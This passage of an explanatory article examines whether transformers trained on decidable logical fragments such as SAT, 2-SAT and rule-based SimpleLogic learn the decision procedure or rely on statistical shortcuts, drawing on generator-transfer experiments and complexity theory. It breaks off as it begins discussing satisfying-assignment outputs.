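# Do transformers trained on decidable logical fragments learn the decision procedure or memorize?

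## What is a decidable fragment, and what would count as learning its decision procedure?

A decidable fragment is a restricted part of a logic for which some algorithm always halts with the right answer to any yes-or-no question of a given kind. Propositional logic is the best-known example. It joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", and the usual question is whether a set of such statements can all be true together. Other examples are reasoning with if-then rules and Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition and order but without multiplication.

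These fragments are convenient for testing transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, because an ordinary program can correctly label as many problems as an experimenter wants. Experimenters train a transformer on problems and answers, sometimes adding a solver's intermediate steps, and then test it on problems outside the training set. Transformers often score high, but the scores are hard to interpret because a network can reach the right answers by running a correct method or by exploiting a regularity that happens to correlate with the answers in that particular data.

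### One formula, decided twice

A propositional variable stands for a statement that is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a list of literals joined by "or". An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies a set of clauses if each clause contains at least one true literal. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the question of whether such an assignment exists. Restricting SAT to clauses loses little generality. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) notes that every propositional formula can be converted into a set of clauses that is satisfiable exactly when the formula is, with only a proportional increase in length.

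Take three variables p, q and r, and four clauses:

- p
- not-p or q
- not-p or r
- not-q or not-r

In words, p is true, p implies both q and r, and q and r cannot both be true. The crudest way to decide the formula is to try every assignment in a truth table.

| p | q | r | A clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | not-q or not-r |
| true | true | false | not-p or r |
| true | false | true | not-p or q |
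| true | false | false | not-p or q |
| false | true | true | p |
| false | true | false | p |
| false | false | true | p |
| false | false | false | p |

Every row makes at least one clause false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The method never fails, but the table has 2^n rows for n variables. With fifty variables, that is more than a thousand trillion rows.

Unit propagation is faster than building a truth table. A clause with a single literal requires that literal to be true, so the first clause makes p true. Not-p is then false, and removing it from the second and third clauses leaves only q in one and r in the other, so both must be true. That makes both literals of the last clause false, so the four clauses cannot all be true together.

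The example also shows why testing satisfiability can answer questions about proof. A set of statements entails a conclusion exactly when the set plus the conclusion's negation is unsatisfiable. The fourth clause above is the negation of "q and r", and it cannot be true together with the other three, so those three entail "q and r". *Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025) uses this equivalence to turn questions about valid inference into questions about satisfiability.

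Unit propagation alone can get stuck. The four clauses "p or q", "p or not-q", "not-p or q" and "not-p or not-q" are jointly unsatisfiable, but unit propagation can't start because none of them is a single literal. The classic remedy is the DPLL procedure, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, which assumes a value for a variable, deduces what it forces, and backtracks on contradiction. Here, assuming p true forces both q and not-q, and so does assuming p false, so the procedure returns "unsatisfiable".

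### Decidable does not mean fast

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) defines a decision problem as an assignment of 0 or 1 to every valid input string. A decision procedure for that problem is an algorithm that halts on every valid string and outputs the assigned value. The definition doesn't require a particular speed or method, so truth tables and DPLL are both decision procedures for SAT.

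Under the definition, a single algorithm must answer infinitely many questions. Dean and Naibo (2024) illustrate this with prime numbers in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*. Trial division settles whether any given number is prime, so primality is decidable. Whether a given mathematical statement follows from the standard axioms of set theory is also a yes-or-no question about a string of symbols, but no algorithm answers it correctly for all statements. First-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to the propositional connectives, is undecidable too. Logicians recover decidability by restricting it, for instance to formulas with only two variables. In the classification that Madusanka and colleagues cite, this fragment is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so provably no algorithm can decide it in time polynomial in the length of the input.

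Complexity theory sorts decidable problems by such costs, and three fragments of propositional logic will come up again and again.

Definite clauses are rules of the form "if A and B, then C", with one positive conclusion; a fact is a rule without conditions. Forward chaining decides whether a statement follows from them by applying every rule whose conditions are already proved and repeating until nothing new appears. No rule needs to be applied twice, so the procedure stays fast even with thousands of rules. Reasoning with the slightly wider class of Horn clauses, which also allows clauses with no positive literal, is complete for P, meaning that every problem solvable in polynomial time reduces to it.

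2-SAT allows two literals per clause. Each clause "p or q" is equivalent to two implications, from not-p to q and from not-q to p. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when chains of these implications lead from some variable to its negation and back. Following such chains takes very little memory, and 2-SAT is complete for NL, the class of problems within P that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve in logarithmic space.

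3-SAT, which allows three literals per clause, is complete for NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Testing a given assignment against a list of clauses is fast, but finding one that satisfies them all may take a long search. Whether every problem in NP is also in P remains open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow restated his belief that the two classes differ and added that nobody has a good approach to a proof. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Fortnow notes that even if P and NP differ, solvers and neural networks can still do well on the problems people actually have.

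Older papers on this subject often lean on a stronger assumption, which no longer stands. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant c above zero every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm and a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic followed with its own. For formulas with n variables and m clauses of any fixed length k, the running time that Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) is

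(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The factor log log n / √(log n) tends to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every constant c. The drop is very slow. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the hidden constant, the factor is still about 0.97 at a million variables. The bound is also far from polynomial, so it doesn't resolve P versus NP. Nothing changes for solvers in practice either. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the refinement of DPLL that modern solvers use, which adds a new clause after each contradiction to avoid repeating it. DPLL's exponential worst case also still holds, because it was proved without assuming the hypothesis.

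### An answer in one pass, or after a chain of thought

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, such as variable names, negation signs and brackets, and turns each into a vector that also encodes its position. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw in information from other positions (only earlier ones, in models that generate text), and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score for every possible next token. In the simplest experiments, the next token is the whole answer. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), for example, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues give a two-layer transformer a 2-SAT formula followed by a colon and read off one letter, s for satisfiable or u for unsatisfiable. All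 the reasoning has to fit into one pass through two layers, however long the formula. With a chain of thought, the model instead writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each new token joins the input for the next pass. The model can write down an assumption, what follows from it and where it fails, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. A long enough chain removes theoretical limits on what a single pass can compute.

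### Four things a model might have learned

Suppose a transformer scores 99% on fresh test problems. Four explanations are worth separating.

The transformer might have stored its training examples and their answers. This is rote memorization, and it gives no useful output for a formula outside the training set.

The model might have learned a shortcut, a rule other than the intended procedure that gives right answers on the training distribution. An example is "Answer unsatisfiable when there are many clauses for few variables." This rule relies on a statistical feature, a countable property of the problem that correlates with the answer, and it works as long as that correlation holds.

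A bounded procedure is correct on every input, but only up to a fixed size. For example, a network could have 32 internal detectors, one for each assignment to five variables, and answer "satisfiable" when any detector fires. It would be correct on every five-variable formula, but handling a sixth variable would require 32 more detectors. The central theorem of Pan and colleagues is about bounded procedures. They prove that for any limits p and c, some transformer with a chain of thought decides every 3-SAT formula with at most p variables and c clauses. Raising the limits requires a different transformer.

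A general procedure is correct on inputs of every size, as truth tables and DPLL are when written as programs. Only a general procedure counts as a decision procedure for the whole fragment.

| What the model learned | New problems, same generator | Same size, different generator | Larger problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote memorization | chance | chance | chance |
| Shortcut | mostly right | often wrong | often wrong |
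| Bounded procedure | right | right | unreliable |
| General procedure | right | right | right |

A trained network is rarely perfect even on familiar data, so in practice it counts as having learned a procedure if its errors are scattered and it does not systematically fail on any kind of formula. No finite set of tests can prove that the procedure is general; tests can only fail to refute this at the sizes tried. A model may also learn a correct procedure that is not the one its trainers intended. For example, a model trained on DPLL's answers that ended up running truth tables would still have learned to decide the fragment, though only for problems small enough for the model to fit the whole table.

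### Counting out rote memorization

A simple counting argument makes rote memorization an unlikely explanation for most of these experiments' results, although it is the main alternative to reasoning in the popular question "does it reason or does it memorize?"

Palumbo and colleagues trained a network on 2-SAT formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, among the smallest problems in use. Five variables form ten pairs, and each pair gives four clauses because each variable can be negated or not, so there are 40 possible clauses with two different variables. There are 847,660,528 sets of ten such clauses. The network trained on 60% of a dataset of two million formulas, so it saw at most about one in 700 of these sets. It scored 99.76% on test data that were half satisfiable and half unsatisfiable, where a network that had only stored examples would have scored close to 50%.

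Many of those 847 million formulas are equivalent. Selsam and colleagues point out that satisfiability doesn't change if one renames the variables throughout a formula, or swaps a variable with its negation wherever it occurs. For five variables there are 120 renamings and 32 patterns of swaps, which give 3,840 combinations and reduce the number of different problems to somewhat more than 220,000. A training set of 1.2 million could well contain an equivalent of most of them. To benefit, though, a network would have to recognise that two formulas are equivalent under renaming and sign changes, which takes a good deal more than storage. The number of different problems also grows fast with size. With ten variables and 43 three-literal clauses there are about 10^75 formulas, and dividing by the 3.7 billion symmetries still leaves around 10^65, far too many for a training set to cover.

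Memorizing problems and their answers is still a worry in other settings, such as large language models, which train on much of the public internet. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) generated random formulas for *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* partly because benchmark problems can leak into training data. For a network trained from scratch on random formulas, the serious alternative to learning the procedure is learning a shortcut.

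### Where random 3-SAT gives the answer away

Shortcuts are easy to find because the obvious ways of generating problems leave hints in them. Random 3-SAT is the best-studied case. Each of a formula's m clauses contains three variables drawn at random from a set of n, each negated with probability 1/2. The important quantity is the ratio of clauses to variables, m/n.

Any one assignment satisfies a random three-literal clause with probability 7/8, since only one of the eight sign patterns makes the clause false. A random formula with n variables and m clauses therefore has an expected 2^n × (7/8)^m satisfying assignments. Once m/n exceeds about 5.19, this number shrinks towards zero as n grows, so almost every such formula is unsatisfiable. The shift from nearly all formulas being satisfiable to nearly none happens at a lower ratio, because a minority of formulas with very many solutions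 raises the average. Hazra and colleagues put it at about 4.267, where a random formula is equally likely to be satisfiable or not. The shift gets sharper as n grows.

So a model can do very well on a carelessly sampled dataset by dividing the number of clauses by the number of variables and comparing the result with 4.267. This method ignores which variable occurs where, yet it gives the right answer for nearly every large formula that is not close to the threshold. Madusanka and colleagues likewise call success on problems from the whole range a poor test of a system's grasp of logical principles. The ratio doesn't help close to the threshold. Ordinary solvers also slow down there, and the running time of MiniSat, a standard solver, peaks around it.

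Hazra and colleagues used this to probe large language models not specially trained on SAT. They drew about 5,000 formulas with at most ten variables, at ratios from 1 to 11, and asked for a satisfying assignment or a statement that none exists. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, all long since superseded, did well away from the threshold but fell to about 10% near it. DeepSeek R1, which writes a long chain of thought, did better near the threshold than the others did in the easy regions. Hazra and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of statistical shortcuts. Some of it may come from guessing, since satisfiable formulas near the threshold have few solutions and a guessed assignment is less likely to be one of them. The accuracy of every model except R1 rose with the share of assignments that satisfy the formula.

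Other fragments have their own thresholds. Random 2-SAT problems change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at one clause per variable. Madusanka and colleagues located the thresholds for their fragments of English by sampling, and kept only problem sizes at which between 35% and 65% of random problems were satisfiable. This removes the crudest cue, problem size, but leaves others. For example, a variable that is never negated can safely be set to true, so a formula with many such variables is more likely to be satisfiable, even at the threshold.

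### Telling a shortcut from a procedure

The most direct check is to test the model on formulas of the same size from a different generator. A correct decision procedure gives the right answer however a formula was generated, so a clear drop in accuracy is strong evidence that the model hasn't learned one. High accuracy is weaker evidence that it has, since formulas from both generators may share a pattern that correlates with the answer.

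Selsam and colleagues went further and designed their formulas to remove these hints. Their generator adds random clauses one at a time until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. At that point, every assignment that satisfied the earlier clauses must make all the literals of the last clause false, so negating any one of those literals makes the formula satisfiable again. The result is a pair of formulas with opposite answers that differ only in the sign of one literal. In the example at the start of this section, replacing "not-p or r" with "not-p or not-r" has the same effect, because the assignment with p and q true and r false then satisfies all four clauses. The two formulas in a pair have the same number of clauses and variables, and almost any other count is nearly the same. In formulas with 40 variables and nearly 200 clauses, the difference is one literal in about a thousand. An LSTM,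 an older kind of sequence network, could not get above 50% even on its own training data. Selsam and colleagues' main network, NeuroSAT, reached 85%. It is not a transformer. It passes messages between literals and clauses, and its design builds in the symmetries under renaming and negation that a transformer would have to learn. These pairs are a hard test of whether a network takes the whole formula into account, but they too come from a single generator, so a network trained on them still needs to be tested on other formulas.

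Neither check distinguishes a bounded procedure from a general one, so experimenters also test on problems larger than any in training. If accuracy holds up, that is good evidence of length generalization. If it collapses, the procedure may be bounded, but a network could in principle have the right method and fail because the inputs are unfamiliar. A variable not used in training has a token whose vector was never adjusted, and a longer formula puts tokens in positions the network has never processed.

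A coin flip gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so a test that requires more than the answer is harder to pass by luck. When a model answers "satisfiable", the experimenter can ask for the assignment and check it clause by clause. In tests by Hazra and colleagues, R1 recognised satisfiable formulas accurately, but near the threshold it often failed to produce an assignment that worked. "Unsatisfiable" has no such short certificate, so the steps themselves must prove the answer. If the model writes a chain of thought, a program can check whether each deduction follows from the clauses and the current assumptions, and whether the model tried both values of a variable before giving up on it. A right answer after an invalid step counts as a failure on this test. A chain of valid steps that covers every case proves its answer even if it doesn't reflect the computation inside the network.

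Networks that answer in one pass write no steps to check, so the remaining option is to examine their internal computations. Palumbo and colleagues set two requirements for claiming to have found a network's algorithm. The proposed algorithm's intermediate results should match what the network computes at the corresponding layer, and substituting them for the network's own results there should hardly change its answers. Matching final answers are not enough, since two different methods can agree on every test formula. This kind of inspection can reveal a shortcut before anyone has found a formula on which it fails. However, it still depends on sampling. The error rates that Palumbo and colleagues attach to their description hold for formulas drawn from the distribution they tested, and formulas from a different generator could in principle produce behaviour that the description misses.

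## Why does near-perfect accuracy fall when the problems are generated differently?

Definite clauses are an easy test for a transformer because forward chaining decides them quickly and simple English sentences can express them. In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reported that transformers answered questions about such rules with 99% accuracy. In 2022, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, got similar scores, but accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the program that generated the test problems.

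### Rules in plain English

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, wrote a program that generates sets of facts and rules, such as "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". The task is to decide whether another statement, such as "Bob is green", is true. Each set had up to 16 facts and 9 rules, half of the sets included negation, and a statement that did not follow from the set counted as false. The depth of a provable statement is the number of rules applied in succession in its shallowest proof. A statement already among the facts has depth 0, and "Bob is green" has depth 2.

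Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on ordinary text, to answer true or false in one pass. It scored about 99% on new questions from the same generator. A model trained only on questions up to depth 3 still scored 97.6% at depth 5, but one trained only up to depth 2 scored 37.2% there. Clark and colleagues claimed that the network's answers matched those of a formal reasoner, not that the network was reasoning.

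Two of their other tests were harder for the model. In one, they took statements that the rules proved and deleted one sentence at a time. Deleting a sentence that every proof needs changes the right answer to "false", but it hardly changes how the problem looks, since only one of roughly 19 sentences is gone. The model switched to "false" in only 81% of more than 20,000 such cases and kept answering "true" in the rest. The 81% is more informative than the 99%, because a rule of thumb based on the number of facts and rules would rarely give a different answer after one deletion.

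The other test used six rule sets written by hand, about birds and electric circuits. The model trained on problems up to depth 5 scored above 90% on five of them but only 76.7% on the largest. A model trained only up to depth 1 scored 97.5% on that same set. Clark and colleagues traced the errors to a type of question that their generator almost never produced, and warned that there might be other gaps. They did not systematically test the models on problems from a second generator.

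### A network built by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using a simplified class of logic problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem consists of facts, rules (definite clauses) and one query, and the task is to decide whether the query is provable. The propositional variables, which they call predicates, are adjectives from a list of 150, whose ordinary meanings are irrelevant. For example, a rule reads "If messy and hypocritical and lonely, then shiny" and a fact reads "Alice is tender". A problem has 5 to 30 predicates, at most four times as many rules as predicates, and one to three premises per rule.

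Depth runs from 0 to 6. For a provable query, it means the same as before. For an unprovable one, it measures how far back a search from the query must go before every attempted proof fails. Even within these limits there are more than 10^300 different problems, so a model cannot memorize them all by rote.

Zhang and colleagues first showed that a transformer can solve all of the problems. They used BERT, an older encoder model in which every position can attend to the whole input. They set its parameters by hand, rather than by training, so that it runs forward chaining.

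The construction gives each predicate a signature, a vector that points in a clearly different direction from every other predicate's. The first layer encodes each rule as a vector with four slots, three for premises and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a signature and a truth value. Rules with fewer than three premises get dummy premises that are always true, and a fact becomes a rule whose premises are all dummies.

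Each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. Three attention heads, one per premise slot, match each premise against conclusions elsewhere in the input that have the same signature. A matching conclusion that already counts as true gets the most weight. As a result, a premise receives a value of at least 0.8 if some rule has proved it and at most 0.2 if none has. The layer's feed-forward network adds the three values to get a sum s and sets the truth value of the conclusion to

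10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If all three premises are proved, s is at least 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and the formula gives exactly 1. If even one is unproved, s is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2, and the formula gives 0. The conclusion therefore becomes true exactly when all the premises are.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a BERT with n layers can in this way solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps. BERT-base, the smaller standard version, has 12 layers, and their copy of it with hand-set parameters solved every problem up to depth 10. The procedure is bounded, but it is enough for SimpleLogic, which stops at depth 6. Lack of capacity therefore can't explain any failure by BERT-base on these problems. The proof doesn't show whether training would ever find such parameters.

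### Rules first or labels first

Sampling problems uniformly from SimpleLogic would not be very useful, because over 99.99% of them have 30 predicates and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two generators that sample the size of the problem first, so that small problems are included too.

Rule-Priority, or RP, draws the facts and rules at random and works out the answer afterwards. Suppose it has six predicates, A to F, and draws the facts B and C along with three rules:

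- if A and B, then D
- if B, then E
- if B and C, then F

Forward chaining proves E and F in the first round. It then stops, because nothing proves A and the first rule never applies. The answer is true if the random query is F and false if it is D.

Label-Priority (LP) works in the opposite order. It arranges the predicates in layers, randomly assigns each a truth value, and then chooses rules consistent with those values. For example, A might be false and B and C true in the first layer, with D false and E and F true in the second. The true predicates in the first layer, B and C, become the facts. Each predicate in the second layer gets a rule whose premises share its truth value, such as "if A, then D", "if B, then E" and "if B and C, then F". LP then adds random rules, but rejects any that would derive a false predicate from true premises. It can keep "if A and B, then D" because A is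 false, but it rejects "if B and C, then D" because that rule would make D provable.

These two examples differ by a single rule, and the same predicates are provable in both. According to Zhang and colleagues, each generator can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, and the two generators differ only in how often they produce each problem.

Zhang and colleagues generated 80,000 problems per depth with each method, 560,000 in all, and trained BERT-base on one set, the other, or both. They also made LP*, a variant of LP in which a predicate tends to have more alternative proofs. The table gives percent accuracy at each depth, and each column heading names the training data first.

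| Depth | RP, tested on RP | RP, tested on LP | LP, tested on LP | LP, tested on RP | Both, tested on both | Both, tested on LP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
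| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

A model trained on problems from one generator does well on those problems and badly on the other generator's. At depth 2, BERT trained on LP gets 99.9% of LP problems right but only 53.0% of RP problems. Training on both generators fixes this, but the model still does badly on problems from a generator it wasn't trained on, and its accuracy at depth 6 drops to 55.2% on LP*. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that training on more generators would eventually produce a model that could reason.

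Unfamiliar input is a poor explanation for the drop in accuracy. RP and LP problems use the same adjectives, sentence templates and range of sizes, so the test contains no tokens or positions that the model didn't see in training.

### Why the number of rules gives the answer away

Part of the explanation is a property of logic itself, which is that adding a rule never removes a proof. As RP adds random rules to a problem, the share of predicates that are provable therefore rises on average, and so does the chance that a randomly chosen query is provable. In the RP data, 49.9% of queries are provable in problems with 38 rules and 92.7% in problems with 80. A model could therefore do well on the larger problems by counting rules. The ratio of clauses to variables in random 3-SAT helps predict the answer for a similar reason, since adding a clause never creates a satisfying assignment.

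The argument assumes that the generator picks the rules without regard to the answer. LP takes the answer into account, but Zhang and colleagues also measured a rising pattern with LP, with a somewhat different curve.

Some giveaways are accidents of a dataset. In PARARULE Plus, another collection of rule problems in English, every question with the answer "false" contained the word "not" and no question with the answer "true" did. *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (2025) reports that transformers easily reached perfect accuracy. Rewording some of the questions was enough to break the link between "not" and the answer. The rule count is harder to remove because it doesn't come from careless wording.

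Other features also help predict whether a query is provable. More facts make a query easier to prove, while longer rules are harder to apply because all their premises have to hold. Zhang and colleagues capture the second effect with the branching factor, the average number of predicates per statement when each fact counts as a rule of length one. The RP example above has two facts and three rules with three, two and three predicates, so its branching factor is (2 + 8) / 5 = 2. In RP data, a query is less likely to be provable when the branching factor is higher. A network can combine several such features and can presumably find others that nobody has defined.

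Relying on such features does lasting harm only if they are misleading on other data, as they are here. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) rebuilt the generators and measured how strongly features correlate with the answer, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feature | RP | LP |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 |
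| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Number of rules that conclude the query | 0.49 | 0.09 |

In RP problems, a query is probably provable if it is the conclusion of many rules. The number of such rules is nearly useless for predicting provability in LP problems, where the generator supplies rules for false predicates as well as true ones. The number of facts and the ratio of rules to facts also correlate with provability, but the correlations have opposite signs in RP and LP problems. A model that learned to rely on either of these two features in RP data would do worse on LP problems than if it had ignored that feature.

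Vompa and Tammet also found that the way earlier work balanced the data by depth left a clue to the answer. Earlier work measured the depth of an unprovable problem by how far back a search from the query must go. Most unprovable problems graded this way need only a few rounds of forward chaining before nothing new follows, whereas a provable query at depth 6 needs six rounds. The number of rounds therefore predicts the answer, even though the data look balanced. Vompa and Tammet instead balance their own unprovable problems by the number of forward rounds.

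### Removing the giveaways

To test whether BERT used the rule count, Zhang and colleagues built a version of RP in which half the queries are provable at each number of rules. Discarding surplus provable or unprovable queries would have distorted the data, leaving only 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, compared with 6,822 problems with 38 rules. Instead, they generated ten times as many problems and selected from those, which took 20 hours on a 40-core machine. They balanced only the problems with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the total, because going up to 110 would have required more than a hundred times the data.

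BERT trained on ordinary RP scored 95.5% at depth 6 on ordinary problems and 88.3% on balanced ones. Since the balanced problems were selected from RP, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had been using the number of rules. At depth 1, accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.3%, so the number of rules mattered mainly where the proofs were long.

Training on the balanced data raised accuracy on LP at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, and accuracy on ordinary RP rose slightly too. This is good evidence that the statistical feature had kept the model from learning a better method. But the balanced model still scored 97.0% on RP problems of that depth, so the gap between the two generators only shrank from 38 points to 29. The rule count alone doesn't explain the remaining gap.

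Balancing several features at once quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a share p of the problems with some combination of features are provable, and p is more than half. To keep the original number of problems while making half of them unprovable, one has to generate

k = 1 / (2 × (1 − p))

times as many. Among RP problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are provable, and k is about 5.5. Narrowing this to problems with a branching factor between 2.65 and 2.75 raises the share to 97.5% and k to 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well gives 99.1% and 55.6. These are minimum costs, since each covers one combination of values and others may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that jointly removing all statistical features is infeasible.

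Editing existing problems takes much less computation than generating problems blindly and throwing most of them away. Vompa and Tammet take a provable problem, remove a rule or fact that the proof needs, and add a similar-looking one that doesn't restore the proof. They also edit unprovable problems to make them provable. As with the SAT pairs of Selsam and colleagues, the two problems in each pair have opposite answers but nearly the same counts. Adding the edited problems to the RP data lowered the correlation between the answer and the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02. The correlation with the number of rules that conclude the query fell from 0.49 to 0.13. Vompa and Tammet add that a powerful network might learn to tell edited problems from originals and treat the two groups differently.

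Removing a shortcut also doesn't guarantee that training will find the procedure. Vompa and Tammet trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch to answer RP problems in one pass. It scored 87.9% on RP but only 56.8% on LP. BERT, a different type of network, had failed to transfer in much the same way. When they added the edited problems to the training data, accuracy rose only to 58.2% on LP and fell to 55.7% on RP, so the network had lost its shortcuts and learned almost nothing to replace them.

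### Had BERT learned any of the procedure?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the failed transfer that a model whose accuracy depends on the generator has not learned to reason. This is sound as a claim about the whole of SimpleLogic, because a network that gets 43% of LP problems wrong at depth 6 does not decide SimpleLogic, however well it does on RP.

BERT trained on RP may still have learned part of the decision procedure as well as statistical features. It scored at least 99.3% on LP problems up to depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3, but its accuracy fell steeply at greater depths. A network that ran two or three rounds of forward chaining correctly and relied on statistical features for the rest would score about the same. The balanced test also suggests this, since reliance on the rule count grew with depth.

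The reverse transfer, from LP to RP, shows a different pattern. BERT trained on LP scored 66.9% on RP problems at depth 1, where any provable query follows from a single rule, so it can't have learned to perform even one round of forward chaining reliably. Its accuracy then rose from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6, but a procedure with too few steps wouldn't improve with depth. The rise more likely comes from some regularity that happens to favour the right answer in deep RP problems.

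So a partly correct procedure is plausible for the RP model but not for the other, although both had the same architecture and equally large training sets. Even for the RP model, accuracy by depth is only indirect evidence. A sharper test would measure accuracy separately on provable and unprovable queries, which Zhang and colleagues combine. Forward chaining that stops too early can miss a proof but can't produce a false one, so all its errors should be on provable queries.

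Shortcuts are also hard to detect at low depth. At depth 0, a provable query appears among the facts, so a model only needs to look it up. Yet RP-trained BERT never quite reached 100% at that depth, even on RP test problems. Zhang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model relies on statistical features, which almost never fully determine an answer. This is weak evidence on its own, since scattered errors are normal in trained networks.

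### Does the failure extend to later models?

Zhang and colleagues say that their result extends naturally to other neural models, and that a model trained on one distribution fails "almost inevitably" on another. Vompa and Tammet's experiments partly support the first claim and contradict the second.

After three changes, the small eight-layer transformer scored 98.4% on RP and 85.7% on LP, without any LP problems in training. First, every position in the problem could attend to every other, as in BERT, whereas the original network could only look backwards. Second, the training data included the edited problems. Third, the network trained on two tasks side by side, answering at once and writing out the steps of forward chaining, with the immediate answer prevented from drawing on the written steps. In the test, the network still had to answer in one pass.

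Accuracy on LP rose with more layers, reaching 99.3% with 24 and 100.0% with 128, for problems no larger or deeper than those in training. Learning from random problems therefore does not have to produce generator-specific failure. The written steps were essential, though. Without them, 32 layers did no better than eight, and accuracy on LP stayed at 61.6%. The network also had an advantage over BERT, because its input tagged each token as a fact, premise, conclusion or query.

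The 128-layer network has far more layers than six rounds of forward chaining require, and its success doesn't show which method it uses. Vompa and Tammet investigated this in a related network that applies a single layer eight times. On RP problems of depth 6, it tended to settle on its answer before the sixth pass, but on LP problems it did so only at the sixth pass or later. They interpreted the early answers as shortcuts and the late ones as forward chaining. If they are right, the same network used both methods.

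An early answer can also come from legitimate deduction, according to the paper's own analysis. A network can merge rules, turning "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C". Each round of merging neighbouring rules roughly halves the length of a chain, so a chain of eight rules takes three rounds. When all rules had one premise, the paper's eight-layer network settled on its answers at about this pace. With three premises per rule, where merging is much harder, it took about as many layers as the proof had steps.

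Larger pretrained models also do better when they work step by step than when they answer at once. Vompa and Tammet tested several open models with about 30 billion parameters on SimpleLogic problems, without training them on the task. When the models had to answer immediately, accuracy on LP was about 50% from depth 2 onwards. Qwen 3, one of these models, scored above 90% on both RP and LP when it could write out its reasoning first. Its parameters were the same in both conditions, so failure in one pass is weak evidence about what a model can do with a chain of thought.

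*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M et al., 2025) compared older and newer models on problems in the style of SimpleLogic. Four models, including BERT and a small version of Qwen 3, were trained on 40,000 problems up to depth 7 and tested up to depth 11. Overall accuracy on problems in ordinary words was between 71% and 76%, and it fell from about 90% on the shallowest problems to about 50% on the deepest. This only partly replicates Zhang and colleagues' 2022 result, because the test changed the depth of the problems but not how they were generated, and the training set was less than a tenth the size of theirs.

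GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that works through a chain of thought before answering, solved all 7,200 problems in two test sets without any training on the task. One set used ordinary adjectives, and the other replaced them with random strings of characters. Counting rules or facts could not produce a perfect score, because these counts only make an answer more likely. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's model from the same year, scored 93% with ordinary words but 65% with random strings, so not every leading model of 2025 had this ability. Roy and colleagues did not switch between generators like RP and LP, but GPT-5 had not trained on their generator's output, so it could not have learned that generator's statistics the way BERT learned those of its own training generator.

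## Do transformers learn what the connectives mean when they must produce a solution?

Counting the rules in a problem helped BERT on SimpleLogic because every answer was either true or false. The count gives little guidance about which variables to make true, so some researchers train transformers to write out a satisfying assignment, which a program then checks against the formula.

Take the formula ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c), where ¬ stands for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, gave formulas to a transformer in Polish notation, which puts every connective in front of the parts it joins and so needs no brackets. The example becomes

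& ! a | b c

The first symbol, &, joins the two parts that follow it, "! a" and "| b c". One correct output is "a 0 b 1", which means a is false and b is true. It omits c because those values of a and b make the formula true whatever c is. The outputs "a 0 c 1" and "a 0 b 0 c 1" are also correct.

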